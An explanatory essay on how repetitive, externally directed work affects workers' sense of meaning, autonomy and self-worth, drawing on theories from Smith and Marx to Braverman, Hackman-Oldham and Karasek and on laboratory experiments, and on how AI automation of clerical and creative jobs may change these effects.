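# Repetitive and externally directed work, its effects on meaning, autonomy and self-worth, and how automation by AI may change them

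## What it means to work to another's goals, and the ways automation can change it

Work is externally specified when someone other than the worker sets its goal, method, pace or standard of success. Most paid jobs fit that description to some degree. Many are also repetitive, meaning the worker does the same short task over and over in the same way. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have asked how such work affects people, especially whether it weakens their sense that the job is worth doing, that they act by choice, and that they have value. The question has come up again because AI can now do many of these tasks, help people with them, or supervise the people who do them.

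For almost two years Theo answered members' calls about policies and claims at a large Australian health insurer, a job he rated 6 out of 10. Andrei's *Theo*, an interview from the Centre for Transformative Work Design at Curtin University, describes the job. Theo worked the same schedule every day, and strict rules covered how he spoke to members, how long he stayed on the phone and how long he could leave between calls. He knew the time of his breaks to the minute, and taking them on time was one of his key performance indicators (KPIs), the targets the company used to measure his performance. He had little say in those targets. He also had to keep his voice calm and patient with callers who did not speak to him that way.

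### Four features that need not go together

Theo's account combines four separate features of his job. The work was repetitive. He had almost no say over its method or pace. The goal of getting members' policies and claims dealt with was the insurer's before it was his. The insurer also used its own KPIs to judge whether he had done well.

Work can have one of these features without the others. A surgeon works for the patient's benefit, and hospitals and colleagues judge the result, but O*NET's *Surgeons*, a profile from the US government's database of occupations, lists freedom to make decisions among the features of the job, alongside the duty to follow established techniques in the operating room. Someone who knits for pleasure makes the same stitch thousands of times, but she picked the pattern, stops when she likes and decides whether the scarf is any good. Insurance clerks are an intermediate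 case. In O*NET's *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*, 59 percent of respondents called repeating the same tasks extremely important to the job and 48 percent reported time pressure every day, but the most common answer on freedom to make decisions was "some freedom".

Two call-centre workers can have quite different jobs. Tammy, who is described in the Centre for Transformative Work Design's *Working in a Contact Centre*, chases people who have not paid their bills. Her employer's goal is to collect money, and charts of individual and team performance hang on the walls and windows. But she chooses her own words and has some control over when and how she does her tasks. She has also found her own purpose in the job, helping people out of debt, which she whispers about so that her boss won't hear. She rated the job 8 out of 10. The gap between her 8 and Theo's 6 is weak evidence,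 because they are only two people, Theo had already left for another employer, and the researchers visited an award-winning centre and call Tammy's situation unusual for the sector. The two cases do show that employers who set targets for phone work still have a lot of room to decide how much say to give workers.

Some statistical evidence supports treating the features separately. Sprigg's doctoral thesis, *Psychosocial risk factors for call centre employees* (2011), used data from 1,141 employees in 36 call centres. Those who experienced more scripting and closer monitoring showed more strain, and differences in work design, such as autonomy and workload, fully accounted for that link. On that reading, scripts harm workers by reducing their autonomy or adding to their workload, and a script that did neither might be fairly harmless. The causal order is uncertain, however, because people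 under strain may also experience the same monitoring as heavier.

### Meaningfulness, task meaning, autonomy and self-worth

Work is meaningful to the extent that people see their job as a whole as useful, significant or purposeful. This differs from job satisfaction. A nurse can find the shifts exhausting and the ward badly run and still think the work matters. *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It* (Nikolova and Cnossen, 2020) found a correlation of 0.33 between meaningfulness and satisfaction with working conditions among some 48,000 workers in 30 European countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step.

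Nikolova and Cnossen measured meaningfulness with two questions from the European Working Conditions Survey, in which workers report how often, from never to always, their job gives them the feeling of work well done and of doing useful work. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 100. The median worker scored about 90, and only about 5 percent chose the low answers, so the index does little to distinguish good jobs from very good ones. Psychologists more often use a longer questionnaire, the Work and Meaning Inventory, which also covers whether work helps people make sense of the world and whether it serves some greater good. No nationally representative survey had included it when Nikolova and Cnossen wrote.

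Task meaning is narrower and refers to how significant a single activity seems to the person doing it. Experimenters often infer it from how long people will keep doing a task and how little pay they will accept for it. Time-use researchers have people rate particular episodes of their day, and their results conflict. Nikolova and Cnossen describe an analysis of American data in which work was associated with less meaning than other activities, and a German one in which work was among the most meaningful activities. They suspect that the American result comes from the method, because ratings of episodes capture passing feelings but miss people's longer-term view. That seems plausible, since someone may well sincerely call their job meaningful in an annual survey and rate one afternoon's calls as worthless. But it doesn't explain the German result.

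Autonomy is the worker's say over what to do, how, when and how fast, and also the feeling of acting by choice. The European survey covers it with six items: whether workers can change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed, take a break when they wish, apply their own ideas, and assess the quality of their own work. Theo, whose breaks were fixed to the minute, would have scored low. The last item is about whose standard counts, so a single autonomy score mixes control over how the work is done with control over how it is judged. The items also concern what the job permits, so a worker who has plenty of latitude but would rather have clear instructions scores as high as one who loves the latitude. Nikolova and Cnossen nonetheless treat the index as a measure of how well the job fits the worker's need for autonomy.

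Self-worth, a person's sense of their own value, is the concept that researchers measure least directly. The standard instrument is the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, ten statements such as "I feel that I'm a person of worth", which *Who Cares What Other People Think?* used to follow a Dutch panel over several years. The statements concern the person in general, so a job's effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else in that person's life. A more specific measure, organization-based self-esteem, captures how far people believe themselves capable, significant and worthy as members of their organization, in the definition that *Validation of the Organizational-Based General Self-Esteem Scale* adopts. This is closer to work, but people who have just lost their jobs have no organization to answer about. *The role of self-endangering cognitions between long-term care nurses' altruistic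 job motives* relied on a single item, "I have high self-esteem". Other studies use stand-ins, such as confidence in one's ability or pride in the result. When a study finds no effect on self-worth, its measure may not have been sensitive enough to detect one.

### From Smith to Taylor

The worry is much older than the questionnaires. In 1776 Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* that people's ordinary employment forms their minds, and that the division of labour was confining most workers to one or two simple operations. A man who never meets a difficulty at work loses the habit of thinking his way around one, Smith wrote, and usually ends up about as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be. He becomes unable to hold a rational conversation, judge the ordinary duties of private life or defend his country. Smith expected this to happen to the great body of the people in every "improved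 and civilized society" unless government worked to prevent it, though he gave no measurements to support his argument. He attributed the harm to repetition and the lack of problems to solve, not to an employer's control, which became prominent in the following century with Karl Marx's idea of alienation.

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor wanted to move control of work from workmen to managers. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) observed that workmen carried the knowledge of their trade in their heads and largely chose their own methods. Under his system, managers collect that knowledge, reduce it to rules, and plan each man's work at least a day ahead, with written instructions that state what to do, how to do it and the exact time allowed. A man who completes the task as planned earns 30 to 100 percent on top of his ordinary wage. At the Bethlehem Steel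 Company, Taylor's team decided that a first-class labourer should load 47 tons of pig iron a day, where the gang averaged 12½. They offered a man Taylor calls Schmidt $1.85 a day instead of $1.15, on condition that he walk when told to walk, sit when told to sit, and not talk back. Taylor held that a worker well suited to his task would grow happier at this pace, but after watching a gang of about 75 for several days, the team had picked out only four men who looked physically able to keep it up.

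### Four routes by which AI can alter a job

By late 2026, AI agents carry out long chains of steps on a computer with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most of the duties that O*NET lists for claims clerks are far shorter, such as checking a form for completeness, calculating the amount of a claim, entering data, and writing to a policyholder about a missing detail. Whether an insurer hands these duties to AI depends on cost, law and trust as well as on what the software can do, and the effect on the clerk depends on what the insurer decides.

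AI may automate only some of a job's tasks. If it takes over data entry, the clerk could spend the day on unusual claims and on people who need help, which would be less repetitive and probably more meaningful. But if it also handles the easy, pleasant calls, the clerk could be left with only furious callers.

Automation may instead help with a task that people still do. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, found firms using generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) to speed up near-routine chores, to predict what an in-house expert would have advised, and to let novices perform as if they had more experience. In each case, the work of professional and technical staff shifted from doing tasks towards overseeing them. Oversight jobs vary in quality. People who run nuclear plants have interesting,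 well-paid work, while those who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their jobs. The study found that oversight of generative AI is beginning to vary in the same way, from tedious checking of machine output to skilled interpretation and troubleshooting.

Software can also direct and rate workers, a practice called algorithmic management. Their tasks may not change. TechTarget's *How AI helped one insurer analyze 100% of calls vs. just 4%* (2026) describes an insurance business where AI raised the share of calls reviewed from 4 percent to nearly all and cut the time per review from 25 minutes to two. This is a promotional case study, so its figures are probably flattering, but it suggests that handlers once judged on a small sample of their calls are now judged on nearly all of them.

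Finally, AI may replace the worker. The United States had 259,000 claims and policy clerks in 2022, and official projections showed that number falling by 2032. Replacement ends the repetition and monitoring, but also the wage and whatever purpose and company the job provided. Nikolova and Cnossen cite research finding that the psychological harm of unemployment far exceeds the harm from lost income, so eliminating a dull job may not benefit the person who held it.

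The technology alone determines little of this. *Humans in the Loop* reports that companies deployed generative AI in widely varying ways and that employees had considerable discretion over how they used it. About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, but its effect on the quality of their jobs was still largely unclear.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have studied these questions in several ways, each with its own weakness. In an experiment, they assign people at random, for example to write with or without an AI tool, so that any difference between the groups comes from the tool or from chance. But the tasks usually last minutes or hours and don't affect the participants' careers, and no laboratory study can reproduce the lifetime of simple operations that Smith described.

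Long-term studies follow the same people for years, so they can show whether a dull job came before low spirits. But researchers cannot assign people to jobs, and someone who already lacked confidence may have ended up in work with little control. These studies also take so long that the jobs may have changed by the time the results are available.

Surveys cover tens of thousands of workers in every sort of occupation, usually at a single point in time. Nikolova and Cnossen describe their survey results as correlational because people who care about meaning probably seek out jobs that offer it, and people who find their job meaningful may work harder and so earn better pay and conditions. Interviews like Theo's and Tammy's show how a rule or a target feels to a worker, but not how common the feeling is.

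Economists also compare industries that installed many robots early with industries that did not. Individual workers had little influence over that decision, so the comparison is less distorted by people choosing their own working conditions. But the industries also differed in other ways, such as their exposure to foreign competition, and an industry average can hide the fact that some workers gained while others lost. It is also unclear how far findings about welding robots in car plants apply to language models in claims offices.

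## Theories of why such work harms people, and what they predict about AI

Smith blamed repetition for dulling workers' minds, and Taylor prescribed both repetition and close control to get more work out of them. Later writers disagree about which feature of such work does the harm. Which feature is to blame matters for AI, because software that takes over the repetitive tasks can leave the employer's control over the rest of the job unchanged or tighten it.

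### Marx: work that belongs to someone else

Karl Marx set out his theory of alienation in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, notes that he never published. He begins with the product of wage work, which belongs to the employer and adds to the employer's wealth. So the harder the worker works, the more power he gives the employer he depends on for a living.

Marx then argues that a worker's product could not be alien to him unless the work itself already belonged to someone else. The worker has sold his activity, so he carries it out under another person's direction. He does it to get food and shelter, and feels like himself only off the job. As evidence, Marx says that people shun labour "like the plague" once nothing compels them to do it.

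Marx also argues that wage labour reduces a specifically human capacity to a way of staying alive. Animals, in his view, produce only what they or their young need at that moment, whereas people can plan, choose a standard to work to and make things beautiful. Wage labour also divides people from one another, since a product and an activity that don't belong to the worker must belong to someone else, who has power over him.

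Marx therefore blames the fact that someone else owns and directs the work. Repetition makes the harm worse, but on his argument even a varied and skilled job is alienated labour if the person doing it has sold that labour. He expected machines under this arrangement to throw some workers back into "barbarous" kinds of labour and turn the others into machines. If he is right, AI that made tasks more pleasant would leave the main harm in place. If an insurer trained a model on its clerks' letters and then replaced the clerks with it, the clerks' own product would be turned against them almost literally.

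Marx's claims about workers' feelings are the weak part of his theory. He wrote that workers are unhappy at work, yet most of the European workers Nikolova and Cnossen studied rated their jobs as highly meaningful. A Marxist can reply that alienation is a fact about workers' position, however they answer a survey. That may be right, but it would mean that no survey could count against the theory.

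### Blauner's curve and Braverman's reply

American sociologists wanted a version of alienation they could measure. Melvin Seeman's *On The Meaning of Alienation* (1959) separated five meanings of the word: powerlessness, meaninglessness, normlessness, isolation and self-estrangement. Robert Blauner's *Alienation and freedom* (1964) kept all of these except normlessness and compared the jobs of printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical operators. It matched each form of alienation with an opposite form of freedom, which Clavey's *Measuring Detachment and Discontent* lists as control, purposiveness, belonging and selfhood.

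Blauner blamed the splitting of work into fragments. A craft printer does a whole job and controls how he does it. Machine-tending breaks the work into smaller pieces, and the assembly line breaks it into the smallest, with a conveyor setting the pace. But in a plant where materials flow through continuously, machinery does the repetitive operations, and each worker supervises a larger share of the process. Alienation should therefore rise from the craft shop to the assembly line and fall with full automation.

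Blauner had some evidence for the fall, since workers in an automated oil refinery turned out to be less alienated than common sense would suggest. He also limited his claim, noting that only about 5 percent of production followed the model of the car assembly line and that automation would not touch some large sectors. Murray Hausknecht, reviewing the book in *Dissent* (*Alienation And Factory Workers*), objected that Blauner came close to treating alienation as a matter of job satisfaction. Measures of alienation did become rather narrow. In his thesis comparing car craftsmen, assembly-line workers and refinery monitors, Shepard defined meaninglessness as failing to see how one's job relates to other jobs in the organization, but a refinery monitor could understand that connection and still think the work pointless.

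Ten years after Blauner, the American Marxist Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* that automation usually takes skill away from workers. He starts from the difference between planning work and carrying it out. A craftsman does both, but under Taylor's system managers took over the planning. An employer can then divide the job further and pay only for the skill each part requires. Braverman called this the Babbage principle, after Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines.

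Braverman's strongest example is the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following coded instructions. Writing the code takes knowledge of metal-cutting that skilled machinists already had, so they could have both programmed and run the tools. Employers almost never arranged the work that way, and usually replaced the machinist with three kinds of worker, each of whom needed less training. Braverman cites a comparison in which training an operator in the old methods cost about twelve times as much as training one for numerical control, which he translated into four years of training versus four months.

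For the general pattern, he relied on James Bright of Harvard Business School, who ranked machinery on seventeen levels of mechanization. Bright judged that the skill required of operators rises over the first four levels, where the worker still controls the tool. It then declines, and falls sharply over the top six, where the machine corrects its own action. Bright called this a "hump" in skill requirements.

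Blauner saw alienation fall at the same stage of automation where Bright saw skill collapse. Both could be right, because Blauner studied how people experienced their work and Bright studied what the work demanded of them. A refinery operator may enjoy a calm shift and the company's trust while using little of what he knows. Braverman would have counted that as degraded work, and he complained that sociologists who asked workers how they felt were measuring only how well the workers had adjusted. Knight (1980), in *Back to Work*, thought this left a gap in Braverman's own theory, which explains little about how workers understand what is happening to them. Knight also pointed out that Bright's was only one of many studies of automation.

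Knight read Braverman as describing a steady decline in skill. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) disputes the common version of that reading and reports that Braverman thought it too simple. Braverman's text partly supports both sides. He accepted that some workers advance in fast-growing industries, but he held that their gains hide a long decline in the skill of the working class as a whole.

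Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* highlights Braverman's passage about pins, the product Smith used to illustrate the division of labour. A single machine now performs all the steps Smith described, so a group of workers could share its design, repair and operation, and nobody would need to spend a lifetime on one step. Braverman argued that managers, not the machines, are to blame for dividing such work up again, which they do because divided labour is cheaper and easier to control. Applied to AI, his argument predicts that insurers will tend to hire cheaper people for narrower roles, even though one claims clerk with a good system could take a case from the first call to the final payment. The prediction would fail wherever an experienced clerk with AI earned the insurer more than several lower-paid ones.

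Studies in the 1980s did not settle the dispute. Vallas and Yarrow (1987), in *Advanced Technology and Worker Alienation*, found several important limitations in research on blue-collar work that had seemed to cast serious doubt on the deskilling prediction.

### Scoring a job

By the 1960s some firms had found that workers' dissatisfaction could cancel out the savings from simplified jobs, and psychologists who advised employers began to recommend enriching jobs instead. Braverman scorned this because he thought managers were offering workers a choice between fixed alternatives on matters that made no difference.

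In the 1970s J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed the job characteristics model, which identifies five features an enriched job should have. These are skill variety (the range of abilities the job uses), task identity (the extent to which a worker completes a whole piece of work with a visible result), task significance (how much the job affects other people), autonomy, and feedback (clear information about how well the work turned out, preferably from the task itself rather than a supervisor).

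Variety, identity and significance lead people to experience the work as meaningful. Autonomy makes them feel responsible for the outcome, and feedback lets them know what the outcome was. Hackman and Oldham thought that motivation depends on all three of these states together, so they multiplied:

Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

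Each feature gets a rating from 1 to 7, so the score runs from 1 to 343. Because the score averages the first three ratings, a high rating on one can make up for a low rating on another. Oldham had noticed this when he worked on an assembly line. His job had little variety or identity, but he found it meaningful because other people depended on it. Nothing can make up for very low autonomy or feedback.

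A hypothetical clerk settles insurance claims and writes to the customers. In one redesign of the job, AI drafts the decisions and letters, and the clerk approves them. In another, AI gathers the documents and fills in the forms, while the clerk talks to customers and decides the claims.

| Version of the job | Variety | Identity | Significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Score | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
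| Before AI | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 107 | 25 |
| AI drafts, clerk approves | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 55 | 19 |
| AI does the paperwork, clerk decides | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 170 | 28 |

Significance stays at 5 throughout because the claims matter just as much to the customers. Feedback improves in both redesigns, assuming the software quickly shows how each case ended. The score still roughly halves when the clerk only approves, but it rises by about 60 percent when the clerk keeps the decisions.

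Researchers have questioned whether the ratings should be multiplied. Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris reviewed the evidence in 1987 and found modest support for the model overall, but adding up the five ratings predicted people's reactions at least as well as the formula. In the example, the sum ranks the three jobs in the same order but changes the size of the differences. The better redesign gains 63 points under the formula and 3 under the sum, while the worse one loses 52 under the formula and 6 under the sum. If an insurer put half its clerks into each redesign, the average score would rise from 107 to 112.5, but the average sum would fall from 25 to 23.5. The two methods would therefore give opposite answers about whether AI had improved the firm's work on average, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either.

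The choice between the formula and a simple sum matters most when one feature scores very low. Suppose the clerk still decides, but the software closes each case and the clerk never hears how it turned out. With feedback at 1, the formula gives 34, a lower score than for merely approving drafts. The sum is 24, almost the same as before AI.

There are other reasons for caution. Hackman and Oldham expected enriched jobs to suit people with a strong wish to learn and accomplish things, but studies of this idea have had inconsistent results. The feedback rating also becomes ambiguous once AI does the drafting, because a letter's success then partly reflects the quality of the software. The formula also leaves out who chose the goal.

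### How someone else's goal can become the worker's own

According to self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, people need autonomy, competence and relatedness, and work harms them when it frustrates those needs. Working toward someone else's goal does not necessarily do so. Deci and Ryan distinguish several ways of pursuing such a goal, ranging from acting purely under pressure to fully accepting it.

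Theo, the Australian call-centre worker who had to take his breaks on the minute, can illustrate the scale. He might have kept to the schedule only because a late break would hurt his performance figures. He might have done so because being late would make him feel guilty, in which case he would have internalised the pressure without agreeing with the rule. He might have accepted the rule because a late return leaves colleagues with a longer queue, or because punctuality was part of the kind of person he wanted to be. Deci and Ryan count these last two reasons as autonomous, even though the employer wrote the rule. They treat intrinsic motivation separately because it means doing something out of interest, and few people would follow a break schedule for that reason.

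People come closer to accepting a goal when they understand the reason for it, have some choice in how to reach it, feel able to do so, and trust those who ask it of them. Tammy, the debt collector who saw her work as helping people out of debt, had come a long way towards accepting her work, though for a purpose that was not her employer's. Her case also suggests a Marxist objection. A worker who finds her own purpose in a job may be more content and easier to manage, while the employer's goal and the ownership of the proceeds do not change.

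The theory gives a less mechanical prediction for AI than the job characteristics score does. A clerk who approves drafts may do well if her knowledge lets her catch errors that matter, she can overrule the system, and she agrees with the insurer's goals. She will do badly if the system outperforms her at everything she was proud of. Software that allocates work or sets targets without giving reasons is a particular problem, because workers need to know the reasons before they can accept them. The theory also underlies many laboratory experiments on rewards and evaluation.

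### Demands and control

The American researcher Robert Karasek was more interested in health than motivation. His demand-control model, published in 1979, describes a job by how demanding it is, in workload, pace and conflicting pressures, and by how much latitude the worker has. Latitude combines the authority to make decisions with the chance to use a range of skills.

Demands put a person on alert. Someone with latitude can turn that energy into action by changing the order of tasks, trying another method, or taking five minutes after a bad call. Karasek argued that mental strain comes from staying on alert without that latitude. High demands combined with high latitude make an active job, in which people learn. Low demands and low latitude make a passive job, in which skill and initiative gradually fade, much as Smith feared.

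Under this model, the effect of AI depends on how it changes workload and control together. If a chatbot answers the easy calls, human agents lose the rest those calls gave them, and their strain should rise if they have no more control than before. A clerk who approves drafts at a comfortable pace has a passive job. If the employer raises the quota from, say, 15 letters a day to 60, the job becomes high-strain, although the task hasn't changed. Sprigg found that autonomy and workload accounted for the link between call scripts and strain, which fits the model.

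It is unclear whether latitude protects people from heavy demands or only benefits them separately. If it protects them, an employer could introduce AI, speed up the work and compensate by giving workers more say. If the two effects simply add, more say would not reduce the harm from the faster pace. Epidemiologists have found the separate effects easier to detect than the protection. The measure of latitude also combines skill with say. A novice who uses AI to handle unfamiliar cases may therefore gain variety but lose the habit of making decisions, and the total could stay the same.

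### Meaning as part of the worker's pay-off

Economists have usually treated work as a cost that people bear in exchange for money. Cassar and Meier (2018), in *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, add a third term to the standard account, so that a worker's pay-off becomes:

U = Y(w, e) + M(θ, x, e) − C(e)

Y is the value of income, which depends on pay (w) and effort (e). C is the cost of effort, including lost leisure. M is the value of meaningful work. It depends on four features of the job (x): the organization's mission, and the autonomy, competence and relatedness of self-determination theory. It also depends on θ, the weight a particular worker gives to each feature. A severe lack of meaning, which Cassar and Meier call alienation, makes M negative.

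In this model, meaning (M) depends on effort because workers produce it by working. Trying harder adds meaning in a job that uses a worker's skills, but adds hardly any in a repetitive, unskilled job that nobody acknowledges, where money is the only motive left.

An example with invented numbers shows what this implies. Suppose a worker earns 10 for each unit of effort and gets meaning that she values at 3 per unit. Each unit is harder than the last, and the total strain of e units is equivalent to losing e²/2. She stops at 13 units, when the strain of one more unit would match the pay and meaning it brings, and her net benefit is 84.5. If AI takes over the interesting part of the job and meaning falls to 1 per unit, she stops at 11 units and her net benefit falls to 60.5. Her rate of pay hasn't changed and her output has fallen only modestly, but the job is worth over a quarter less to her.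 To restore both her effort and her net benefit, the employer would have to raise the rate to 12.

Cassar and Meier's equation therefore implies that a profit-seeking employer has a reason to care about meaning, since workers who value a job for itself need less performance pay. It also implies that workers who lose their jobs lose a source of meaning as well as an income. The size of each effect depends on θ, which varies a great deal from person to person. In one survey they cite, 53 percent of workers called making an impact essential to their happiness, and the rest seemed to care less. The AI in the example changes almost nothing for someone whose weights are close to zero.

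The simple trade-off between pay and meaning is the least certain part of this theory. Cassar and Meier describe an experiment in which motivated workers reacted badly to low wages even when they had a lot of autonomy, apparently because the wage seemed unfair. People may also take a good wage as a sign that the employer values their skill. Employers can also misjudge how a mission will affect workers. When Cassar and Meier worked with an Italian company that hired online workers to write slogans, adding an incentive linked to a good cause led the workers to write fewer.

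According to these theories, technology can make work more meaningful by removing repetitive tasks, allowing flexible arrangements and helping people build skills. It can also make work less meaningful by dividing labour more finely and making monitoring easier. It may make work more meaningful in some occupations and less so in the rest, so that inequality in meaning grows alongside inequality in pay.

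### What philosophers add

These theories deal with self-worth only in passing. In *Robots in the Workplace* (2020), Jilles Smids, Sven Nyholm and Hannah Berkers include self-esteem and recognition among five aspects of meaningful work, along with purpose, social relationships, the use and development of skills, and autonomy. They argue that robots could threaten or support each one. A robot that lifts patients might spare a nurse's back and leave more time for conversation, or the hospital might use it to justify giving each nurse more patients.

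John Danaher and Nyholm concentrate on achievement in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). A good result counts as someone's achievement only if it comes to a sufficient degree from that person's own ability and effort. As machines contribute more, good results may continue while fewer of them count as anyone's achievement. Danaher and Nyholm present this as the reverse of the familiar worry that no one may be properly to blame when an AI system does harm. The clerk who approves drafts could be in an especially unpleasant position, because the software wrote the good letters but her name is on the approval of any that contain mistakes.

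Their argument is strongest for people who take pride in doing a difficult thing well. It is weaker for routine work, which may have involved little achievement even before automation. It also leaves room for new achievements, since getting a good result from an unreliable system can be difficult, though much depends on whether customers and managers recognize that difficulty.

Creative work is a hard case for every theory here, because many people choose it for the activity rather than the pay. *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (Montefiore and colleagues, 2026) assesses how AI affects task integrity, skill cultivation, task significance, autonomy and belongingness for specialist creative workers, creative workers in other industries, and support staff. AI could open creative work to more people and let one person do tasks that had been scattered, but it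 could also erode skill and autonomy and leave workers isolated.

They argue that these effects can cascade, reinforce one another or compensate for one another. This is a problem for any score that rates the features of a job separately. For example, being able to produce a whole picture book alone gives an illustrator more task integrity, but may also mean they no longer work with a designer or an editor.

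Montefiore and colleagues also expect creative practice to shift from making things to choosing among them, or from "creation to curation". This needn't be a loss. A magazine editor spends much of the day judging other people's drafts, but can also commission a piece, reject it, send it back with reasons and take some credit for the issue. Someone who picks one of four generated images to fit a client's brief, and must pick forty more that morning, has the limited kind of choice that Braverman mocked. Montefiore and colleagues also foresee a penalty for using AI and more precarious careers, which would make recognition harder to get.

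### Drudgery removed or residue left

These theories support two opposed forecasts. In the hopeful one, AI takes over form-filling, copying and checking, and leaves people with judgement, skill and contact with others. Blauner's refinery is the precedent. This forecast depends on the dullest tasks also being the easiest to automate, which was a reasonable assumption for conveyors and adding machines. Generative AI weakens that assumption because it writes, draws and programs, and many people chose their occupations in order to do those things.

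In the pessimistic forecast, which is Braverman's expectation, employers automate whatever saves the most money and leave people the remaining tasks. Those might be handling angry callers, dealing with exceptions that the system can't classify, and checking output that is nearly always right. In Karasek's terms, some of these jobs would be high-strain and others passive. The remaining tasks are also changing. Refineries kept operators partly because the plant could not diagnose its own faults. As AI agents learn to deal with faults and exceptions, an insurer may keep a person on a claim mainly because the law or the customer requires one. By every theory here, a job that exists to provide a signature would be a poor one, except perhaps for someone who mostly wants the wage.

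In both forecasts, AI takes over a great deal of routine work, so counting the tasks it has taken over cannot show which forecast is right. Better evidence would be whether workers can still refuse what the system proposes, whether they learn how their cases ended, and whether the employer raises quotas because of the time saved.

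## Experiments on purpose, choice and being judged

Theo's scripts, his targets and his employer's goal all came in one job, so his account cannot show which of them harmed him. An experimenter can change one feature while holding the task and pay constant. Economists have not often done this. For *The Economics of Meaningful Work*, Hendriks and Cnossen (2026) searched the top quarter of economics journals for English-language work on the subject and found 43 relevant articles, including research that was not experimental. Most of the evidence on rewards and judgement comes from psychologists, who started earlier.

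### Work that comes to nothing

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, use a minimal definition of meaningful labour. Somebody has to recognise the work, or it has to have some point, even one the worker doesn't care about. They then tried to remove both the recognition and the point from simple tasks.

In one experiment, 40 male Harvard undergraduates followed instructions to build Lego figures of 40 pieces each. The first figure paid $2.00, each one after that paid 11 cents less, and the students could stop whenever they liked. For half of them, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed back the same pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second built 7.2. The median student stopped at $1.01 per figure in the first group and $1.40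 in the second, so dismantling the figures raised the pay students required by about 40 percent.

Fast builders give up less time per figure, so they should build more of them. They did when the finished figures piled up, with a correlation of 0.84 between speed and output. When the experimenter took the figures apart, the correlation was only 0.25 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Builders speed up with practice, which inflates the first correlation, but the gap remained when Ariely and colleagues measured speed by each student's first figure alone. Students who were good at the task apparently lost most of their reason to continue when their figures were taken apart.

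The other experiment used a duller task. A group of 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of adjacent s's. The first sheet paid 55 cents, and each further sheet paid 5 cents less. Some students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked each one over and filed it. Others handed in unnamed sheets, which the experimenter put on a pile without looking at them. The rest saw their sheets shredded immediately. Students whose work was looked at completed 9.0 sheets on average, compared with 6.8 for those whose work was ignored and 6.3 for those whose work was shredded. Nearly half of the first group kept going until the pay reached zero. The difference between the other two groups was small enough to be chance, so ignoring the work discouraged people about as much as destroying it.

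Lost purpose may not explain all of these results. Writing your name on a sheet makes you accountable as well as recognised, and a student alone with an experimenter who politely accepts each sheet may find it awkward to stop. Ariely and colleagues compare pointless work to making prisoners dig holes and fill them in again. That is also a display of power, so a student who watches someone undo his work may be reacting to the insult. Each group had only 20 to 35 people, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

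### The same task with a reason attached

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested the idea on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They posted a job on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 2,471 workers in the United States and India took it. The job was to click on the exact centre of each of 90 objects in an image, which took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, and the rate fell by a cent per image until it levelled off at 2 cents.

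Workers saw one of three versions of the instructions. The first thanked them and explained that researchers had more pictures of tumour cells than they could label. The second called the cells "objects of interest" and gave no reason for the work. The third was the same as the second but warned that the labels would not be recorded.

| | Told the purpose | Told nothing | Told the labels would be discarded |
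|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Objects marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |
| Rating of the task's meaning (out of 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

People who were told the purpose of the work were more likely to take part and kept going for longer, but they were not reliably more careful. People who were warned that their labels would be discarded did about as many images but marked them less precisely. A simple explanation is that they had no reason to click carefully on labels that would be thrown away.

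Chandler and Kapelner also conclude that people accept less money for meaningful work. This is their weakest claim, because the differences in hourly earnings could easily be chance. The literature is split on this point. *Work Meaningfulness and Effort* (Cnossen and Nikolova, 2024) lists several experiments in which people demanded less pay for a task that seemed significant, and puts Chandler and Kapelner's among those in which they did not.

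Workers who knew that their labels would be discarded rated the task about as meaningful as workers who had been told nothing. One person in the uninformed group wrote that they had "assumed the 'objects' were cells", so some people had evidently supplied their own purpose. But only people who finished an image and stayed to collect their pay filled in the survey, and anyone who found the work absurd had probably left by then. The images were doctored look-alikes made for the experiment, so the extra effort came from what workers believed about their labels. An employer could get the same effort by giving workers a false purpose, at least for a while.

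Chandler and Kapelner had expected Indian workers to care less about purpose, since more of them relied on the site for their main income. They found no difference between the two countries in how purpose affected output, although it raised Americans' ratings of the task's meaning by 1.3 points and Indians' by 0.6. The output result is some evidence against the idea that only well-off people care what their work is for.

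### Whose purpose it is

Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, used the 2012 American presidential election to see what happens when workers dislike the goal of their work. They surveyed students' politics and, starting a couple of weeks later, had them address and stuff campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio, a task that real campaign volunteers do. They randomly assigned each of the 207 students to work for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Everyone received $20 for 15 minutes, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar for each letter.

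Students working for the candidate they preferred produced 15.6 letters on average, 72 percent more than the 9.1 produced by those working for his opponent. Much of that gap came from students who refused to work. Between 25 and 45 percent of the mismatched students produced no letters, compared with only one matched student. Among those who did some work, the matched students produced 19 percent more. The students could refuse to work and still receive their $20, which few employees can do.

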